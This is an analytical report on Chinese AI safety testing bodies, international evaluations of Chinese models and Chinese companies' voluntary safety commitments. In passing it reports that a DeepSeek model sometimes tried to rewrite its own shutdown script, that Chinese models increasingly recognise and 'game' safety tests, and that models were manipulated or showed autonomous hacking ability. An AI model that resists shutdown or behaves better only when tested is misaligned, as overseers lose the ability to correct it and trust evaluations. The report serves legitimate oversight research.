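CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and runs it with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Companies register their products voluntarily, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT planned to run the 2026 tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results.

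Some of the 2026 tests cover the safety of models that write computer code, the trustworthiness of platforms for building large models, and AI functions on smartphones. Others measure how well AI agents can automate security testing and how much coding an AI system does without help. The range of tests is much broader than at the Shanghai laboratory and closer to ordinary product certification. Only some of the tests concern frontier models, and a company could earn a certificate for a phone without anyone assessing catastrophic risk.

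Voluntary registration also lets companies choose which products to enter. Because a certificate is useful in marketing, they have reason to enter those they expect to do well, and the products most in need of testing may never be entered. A compulsory scheme might still reveal less if nobody kept it up to date. Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, compared three Chinese evaluation programmes in 2025 and rated CAICT's the best for regular updates, partly because the alliance helps it to recruit companies.

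CAICT does find problems in the models it tests. In July 2025 it released results for the coding abilities of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable risk", the best category. A CAICT research report that November covered these and other tests but left most of the results anonymous, so a business choosing a coding assistant could learn that most of the tested models had significant weaknesses but not which models they were.

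Anonymity can help CAICT keep its access to products and engineers, because companies might stop registering if a bad score appeared next to their name. The companies presumably receive their own results and can fix the faults. But customers and foreign institutes can't check whether they have done so, and anonymous results put little public pressure on the companies.

The same November report describes an unnamed reasoning model, released in China in 2025, whose rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to manipulate it. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in another test, conducted with the technology company Ant Group. They found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a new kind of content risk. A model can write something objectionable in its reasoning and still give a harmless answer, so testers who read only the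 answers will miss the problem. But this test was concerned with content, and a high rate would not mean that R1 was dangerous in the sense that the association's founders had in mind in Paris.

### Work at the other members

Researchers at Peking University, another founder of the association, found that some harmless-looking inputs could make R1 reason without stopping. An attacker could use this flaw to waste a provider's computing power. The finding concerned a named model already in use and was made public, as security research usually is, but it came from one group and was not part of a regular testing programme.

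Testers can red-team any model on the market, so BAAI's red-teaming with Singapore does not show that either partner had early access to a frontier model.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating frontier risks, comes mostly from researchers employed by both the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a laboratory at the Institute of Automation. They list the Beijing institute first, and the benchmark carries its name, so researchers who could have built a benchmark for the association built one for its old rival.

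### DeepSeek R1-0528 in Shanghai and the United States

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both tested the Chinese model R1-0528, an update to DeepSeek's R1. Shanghai AI Laboratory included the model in its 2025 report. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for it alongside those of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

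On cyberattacks, the two institutions broadly agree. The Shanghai researchers placed R1-0528 below the yellow line, like every other model in the group. CAISI found that it solved about 36 percent of the problems in Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises that both institutions use, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. In mid-2025, then, R1-0528 was moderately capable at hacking but well short of the best American models. Each institution's finding is more believable because the other, in a rival country, reached a compatible one.

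On a test of graduate-level science, CAISI gave R1-0528 a score of about 81 percent, and the Shanghai laboratory gave it about 70. The two may have used different settings or slightly different sets of questions. The Shanghai figure may also be a mistake, because the laboratory's table lists exactly 69.7 for both R1-0528 and DeepSeek's less advanced V3. A second tester is the easiest way to find such errors, though this one, if it is one, would have little effect on the laboratory's capability score, in which a single general benchmark counts for only about 4 percent.

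Each institution also examined questions that the other left out. CAISI measured political censorship and found R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, repeating about a quarter of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese. The Shanghai laboratory did not include censorship among its seven risks, but it tested for deception, self-replication and hazardous knowledge of biology, on which CAISI gave no scores in its December publication. A full picture would require combining both sets of results with CAICT's work on R1's reasoning.

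Both institutions tested R1-0528 after its release, and neither could say how its successors would behave. A November 2026 report by the World Internet Conference called for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. For R1-0528, readers have to compare the results themselves from published tables, and neither institution has publicly explained to the other why their numbers differ.

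Such comparisons may also become harder. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising a test to recognising one nearly as often as American models. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, so a good result now needs more careful interpretation than it did in 2025.

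### Access at the British and American institutes

The British and American institutes depend on consent, which gives them more than an ordinary customer would get. An example from July 2026 involving a Chinese model shows the difference.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public could already use the model, but Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. The assessment therefore came when a serious warning could have made the most difference.

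The institutes tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own if someone gave it an initial foothold and told it to attack. They noted that the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

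In a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 achieved the most serious type of result in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes published their findings without recommending that Moonshot withhold the weights, presumably because stronger closed models were already on the market, though developers keep control of closed models.

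For the American closed models in the comparison, the testers had versions with the safeguards switched off, unlike the versions on sale. Testers need such versions because a refusal hides what a model can do, and only the developer can provide them. With K3, they had to use the hosted service, whose set-up let them run only some of their tests, so their estimate of its overall ability was less certain. Shanghai AI Laboratory faces the same problem when it tests Anthropic's or OpenAI's models as a paying customer.

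UK AISI has been testing frontier models since November 2023, long enough to track changes over several generations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour had risen from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent. No Chinese body has published a comparable series of test results based on early or privileged access to models.

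The American institute also tests Chinese models without their developers' help. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April by running the published weights on rented computers. It judged the model to be about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and kept some private, which makes its estimate harder to influence by reporting only flattering results or by training a model on known questions.

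CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but it is part of the U.S. Department of Commerce and so has a stake in the rivalry between the two countries. It compared V4 Pro with American models on ability and price, which matters to trade policy at least as much as to safety. The evaluation covered hacking skills but gave no results for deception or for how readily the model refuses dangerous requests. A Chinese official could reasonably see it as an assessment of a competitor. The association does not appear to have published an equivalent evaluation of any American or Chinese model.

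### What Concordia AI can see from outside

Concordia AI, which describes itself as an independent social enterprise, is not a member of the association. It has built the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the most regular public record of risk in Chinese and foreign models. The platform gives models a Risk Index in four areas: cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises Concordia AI's first results, from 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest recorded risk index rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risk, 31 percent for cyberattack and 17 percent for chemical risk. The index stayed low for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, it rose sharply at first and then fell in some areas, which suggests that companies can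 reduce risk in later models if they try.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, the day after the association's workshop and at the same conference. In the headline of its August update in AI Safety in China, it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase may not be directly comparable with the 2025 percentages because the platform had just changed version. Even so, a small organisation outside the state had told the public that several models had passed a warning level, as one might expect a national safety institute to do.

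Repeated tests of public models can show trends, differences between companies and the effect of a new safeguard, but not what an unreleased model does or what a closed model could do with its safeguards removed. A developer may also have found a danger in its own testing without disclosing it.

Concordia AI has gone somewhat further than this with DeepSeek. In November 2026 it published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which found that the model sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. DeepSeek commissioned the work and paid a fee agreed in advance, whatever the outcome. The testing and the conclusions were Concordia AI's own work, and its client had no say over what the report found.

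An evaluator that depends on commissions still has some reason to keep its clients happy. But an embarrassing result about the model's shutdown behaviour was published, which is fairly good evidence that the arrangement worked. It worked less well on timing. The assessment came out more than three months after that version of the model, if "0813" stands for 13 August, as seems likely. DeepSeek may have seen the results earlier.

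The assessment also shows that a Chinese developer will accept independent testing and publication of the results without being legally required to. DeepSeek could have asked the association, but it went to an organisation with staff, a price and a testing method.

### Who pays, who sees the results and what happens next

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution, presumably pays for its own evaluations. British and American taxpayers fund their countries' institutes. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for its assessment. It is unclear how CAICT and the companies that register with it share the costs. The association has no known budget for commissioning a test or renting the computers to run a large open model for weeks.

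Most test results probably never leave the companies. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that readers could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested many of these privately, and a small variant of an older model may not need its own full report.

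No Chinese developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because a member of the association reported a bad result. A delay could have happened quietly, since a company gains little by announcing that its model failed a test. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government.

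Some companies have begun to release models in stages. Moonshot left up to 11 days between the launch of Kimi K3 and the planned publication of its weights, and in September 2026 AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. A company may delay the weights to earn money from its own service before competitors can host the model, so a delay doesn't prove caution. But it gives outside testers time to find problems before the weights are public. K3's delay was long enough for the British and American institutes to publish an assessment, and the association or one of its members could do the same during the next staged release.

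A body outside the association is developing the safety benchmark that the Chinese authorities began to build in July 2026. According to Chen, the industry ministry's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre was recruiting companies and experts to help create the benchmark, which would cover 31 risks. The ministry could already use CAICT's benchmark, but the centre argued that existing frameworks did not meet the need and that industry needed a standard platform to help it comply with the rules.

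If testing is linked to compliance, a bad result could eventually have consequences, which Chinese testing has lacked. But the centre's six headings are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. They include attempts to break a model's safeguards, which are relevant to misuse, but none covers whether a model can help to make a weapon or escape human control. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tests for those abilities but no known role in compliance.

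## The safety commitments that link the association to companies

No company belongs to the association, but at its plenary session in July 2025 its members released voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. These commitments are the association's clearest public link to developers, so they are the best test of whether it connects diplomacy with industry.

To be a bridge in this sense, the association must get companies to act on promises made internationally and help foreign counterparts learn what companies do. A conference that both sides attend does not count if it leads to neither. Suppose Chinese and foreign experts agreed that developers should test every model for hacking skills before publishing its weights. The association would have to take that agreement to a company such as Alibaba, and Alibaba would have to run tests it would otherwise have skipped. A British official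 could also learn through the association how Alibaba decides that a model is safe enough to publish.

### Two sets of promises in 2024

The international promises date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes the commitments as voluntary. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16. On 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had joined. MiniMax is the third Chinese signatory.

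The Seoul commitments center on risk thresholds. Each company promised to decide in advance at what level a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not keep a model below it, it would not develop or deploy that model. Each company was to publish its thresholds and plans in a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, which left 01.AI only a few days to do so.

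The Chinese promises came seven months after Seoul. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of AIIA, the industry alliance that works with CAICT. According to Concordia AI, they promised to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, for example by red-teaming
- strengthen data security
- make AI software and hardware infrastructure more secure
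- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- advance research on frontier AI safety, particularly for AI agents and for robots and other "embodied" AI

The signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, also lists Tencent. Far more of China's leading developers signed AIIA's commitments than signed the Seoul commitments.

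AI Frontiers wrote that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul ones. That is fair for testing, transparency and research, but Concordia AI points out that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on thresholds. Its summary of the six Chinese promises also lists no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold a model back.

This difference is large in practice. Suppose a company tests a new model thoroughly and finds that it can break into a well-defended corporate network without help. A company that had signed only the Chinese commitments would have kept its promise to test. It would also have agreed to have some process for reducing risks, but it could decide for itself that the process had done enough and publish the weights the next day. A Seoul signatory would have to compare the result with a limit it had already published. If it released a model that exceeded that limit, outsiders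 could see that it had broken its commitment.

The Seoul approach also has a weakness, because each company sets its own limits and could set them so high that no model ever reaches them. But critics can at least dispute a published limit.

### The version released in Shanghai

The updated text of July 2025 is called the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, presented it with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These four institutions are half of the association's eight founders. Yu is also secretary-general of AIIA, which had collected the companies' signatures, so he represented both CAICT and AIIA.

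The first five promises stayed the same. The sixth expanded from a promise of research to one of preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing more carefully how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations. Concordia AI notes that the new wording no longer mentions agents or embodied AI and does not define the frontier risks. The promise is now wider but vaguer, so a company could claim to have kept it by studying fraud, without looking at weapons or loss of control.

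In a new seventh promise, companies commit to taking part in global dialogues on AI safety and exchanging experience and good practice in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. This promise comes closest to making the association a link between Chinese companies and foreigners, because companies agree to share something about their work. But it does not specify what they should disclose or to whom, so a company could satisfy it by sending a speaker to a conference.

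The updated commitments still contained no thresholds. The association's founders had called for thresholds in Paris, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to present the new text, published its own thresholds in the same week. The founders may have expected companies to refuse, or CAICT may have wanted to leave most of an existing text alone. Thresholds were the association's most distinctive proposal abroad, and their absence is probably the best evidence that little of its work abroad was reaching companies in 2025.

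A website run by CAICT and AIIA listed five new signatories. Honor and Vivo are best known for smartphones, ZTE for telecommunications equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin for cybersecurity. Their addition made the signatories more representative of Chinese industry, but none of the five is a leading developer of frontier models.

### Did DeepSeek sign the second version?

Accounts of DeepSeek's participation differ. AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round". Concordia AI, which had looked at the new website, described the five newcomers as joining the original group of 17, which included DeepSeek. By its account, there are 22 signatories, including DeepSeek.

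Both accounts could be right if nobody asked the original companies to sign again. Research institutions, not companies, presented the text in Shanghai. The website may have carried over the names from December 2024, in which case DeepSeek had not endorsed the new wording and perhaps few of the others had either. DeepSeek also seems to have been among the companies that disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the original promises, which would be odd if it had withdrawn.

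DeepSeek signed the first version. There is no public proof that it separately signed or rejected the second, and a second signing may never have taken place. The lack of a confirmed signature is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek cares less about safety than its competitors.

### CAICT and AIIA did most of the work

AIIA collected the first signatures seven weeks before the association's launch. Two weeks before the launch, Singer (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Chinese and Western companies were already making similar promises. He saw the coming Paris summit as a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures. The association did not create the commitments or start the convergence between Chinese and Western companies.

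The association gave the commitments a more prominent venue. AIIA probably could not have presented them at a main session of the World AI Conference on its own. The association may also have added the seventh promise, since its purpose is international dialogue, but CAICT had its own foreign contacts and could have thought of it independently. Concordia AI describes the July release as CAICT promoting its own project with the association's backing, which fits the public evidence.

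CAICT also followed up with the signatories, asking them to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It encouraged signatories to share their own methods of evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. CAICT was thus using American companies' policies as examples for Chinese developers, so foreign ideas reached those developers without going through the association.

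### What foreigners can learn from 43 practices

CAICT published the results of this exercise in July 2025 as brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them fairly generic and not very informative about individual companies. A foreign official would not learn from them how many people work on safety at Alibaba, what tests DeepSeek ran before its latest release, or whether a bad test result had ever delayed a model.

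The companies may have told CAICT much more. They had reason to keep it private, since a list of the tests a model failed is useful to competitors and attackers. CAICT may also have promised confidentiality to get honest answers. But in that case, only one member of the association has the information, and there is no public sign that the association has shared even a summary with a foreign institute.

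Its workshop in July 2026, which people from companies attended alongside the foreign guests, was a better opportunity for such an exchange. But the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University does not name the companies in its account of the workshop or mention the commitments, which were then a year old. The association's plans, as the institute describes them, do not include checking or extending companies' commitments.

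Company staff and foreign experts also met elsewhere at the conference. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of observations by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues published by Asia Society, describes the association, other research bodies and major developers appearing together at workshops and international dialogues. Foreigners can therefore meet Chinese developers in person, but it is much harder to establish what they learn from them, particularly when the meetings are closed.

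No foreign institute has said that it changed its assessment of a Chinese model because of something it learned through the association. The British and American institutes relied on their own tests of the public service when they assessed Kimi K3 that month.

### The Seoul promises two years later

In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. Nobody appears to have published a comparable check of the Chinese signatories since, so their compliance in late 2026 has to be inferred from what they have done.

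Of Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, Zhipu has probably moved furthest toward a safety commitment, since some of its staff worked on the 2026 risk framework for open models. But their work on the framework is not a public promise by the company to follow it. Neither MiniMax nor 01.AI appears to have published a framework of its own.

DeepSeek has come closest of any Chinese company to meeting the Seoul commitments, with its release policy of December 2026, although it is not one of the three signatories. The idea of deciding in advance what is too dangerous to release has evidently reached Chinese industry, but whether a company signed the commitments has been a poor predictor of whether it would act on that idea.

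### What companies did in 2026

By late 2026 several Chinese developers were visibly doing more about safety, but it is unclear whether the commitments that link companies to the association contributed to this.

Moonshot's decision about Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October, may be the most interesting because the company gave up some performance. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot lost about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made, and the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

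Removing dangerous material is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away a refusal fairly easily, but has to teach the model whatever it never learned. This advantage may be limited here, because Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Whatever the base had learned about hacking presumably remains. Maier also notes that outsiders could not check Moonshot's figures at launch because the company had not yet released the weights, which it had promised by 4 November.

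AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the decision as coming amid growing fears that AI could make hacking much easier. The British and American institutes' July report on Kimi K3 may have added to those fears. Moonshot is not known to have given the report as a reason, but if it did play a part, foreign testers influenced a Chinese company just by publishing their results.

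Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and opened it to outside developers on 19 August, according to *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, an article from the Chinese business news site 钛媒体. Zhipu published the weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity skills.

Zhipu was unusually frank about the problem. In the model card, its published description of the model, it wrote that these skills had developed faster than it expected, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous version. Zhipu explained that it wanted to strengthen the model's protections first.

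As a Seoul signatory, Zhipu should have been able to point to a limit set beforehand and show which side of it the model was on. In the published explanations, it mentioned strong skills and extra testing but no such limit, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have kept the weights private. Zhipu did, however, delay the release past its announced date.

The licence for GLM-5.3 also contains a narrow safeguard, which requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies, which are also Zhipu's most dangerous competitors, but does not restrict a small group of criminals who download the weights.

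Zhipu also worked with more than ten security teams, including those of Tsinghua, Tencent and Qi An-Xin, to look for flaws in real software. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that they found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, and began reporting them to China's national databases. Tsinghua is a founder of the association, and Zhipu, Tencent and Qi An-Xin have all signed the commitments, but they evidently did not need the association in order to work together. The project also mainly aimed to make other people's software safer, which is useful but does not show how well GLM-5.3 resists misuse.

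ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety has a name that fits the first promise, but it grew out of a data team that the company set up in 2023, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Its work includes finding, cleaning and generating training data and checking its quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Careful control of training data can make a model safer, as Moonshot's decision suggests, but there is no public evidence that the department studies catastrophic risks.

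No known source connects any of these decisions with the commitments or the association. Concordia AI covered all three decisions in its newsletter in September and October 2026 but mentioned neither the commitments nor the association in its headlines. It is unclear whether Moonshot and ByteDance signed the commitments, because published summaries name only nine of the original 17 companies and neither is among those nine.

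Tencent is a better case for the commitments because it did sign them. It published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, which is a detailed report on the model's abilities and risks. The report included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. The fifth promise, on transparency and outside oversight, should produce reports like this. But the report came almost two years after Tencent signed, and Thorbecke attributes the recent change among Chinese companies to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, without mentioning the commitments.

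### Safety as compliance

Alvin Wang Graylin of Asia Society was less encouraged by what he found at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In a report with colleagues, he writes that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found little attention to chemical or biological misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

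His evidence comes from conversations with unnamed people, some of whom had an interest in what they told him. Several argued that American limits on chip sales make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power will test less thoroughly. That may be true, but the argument also serves companies that want more chips. Tencent's report, Moonshot's cut and DeepSeek's release policy also all came after the conference.

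Still, his account is consistent with the fact that leading Chinese developers had rarely published safety results until then, although many of them had promised in 2024 to be more transparent. Decisions made for commercial reasons can also look like caution. Thorbecke counts Alibaba's decision to keep the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed as a notable safety step, but the laboratory leaders Graylin met described the company's reluctance to release some models as a business decision.

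If most laboratories do little more than the rules require, unenforced promises will not change much by themselves. The best argument for them is that they can spread norms before there is a law. A company that has signed has to assign someone to answer CAICT's questions, and that person then has a reason to ask colleagues how they test models. Officials learn what companies can manage, and those who draft rules can start from wording the industry has already accepted. This path is realistic in China, where regulators often use formally voluntary standards as a benchmark. Companies that see safety as a matter of compliance would also be the most likely to change their behaviour once a promise became a rule.

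Some of this may be happening. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials have recently announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, and the companies that signed in 2024 agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout the life cycle. But "life cycle" is so common in AI policy that the shared phrase proves little. A law, standard or company policy that cites the commitments would be better evidence, but none is publicly known, and DeepSeek took its categories of red lines from the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

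The safety norms that have spread so far seem to have done so through CAICT, AIIA and Shanghai AI Laboratory, all of which were working on safety before the association existed. The association could do more with the commitments it adopted, since CAICT has the means to check them. In July 2025 CAICT said it would use disclosure, testing and verification to implement the new version of the commitments, according to IT之家. CAICT does not appear to have published any findings since then on whether a named company has kept its commitments.
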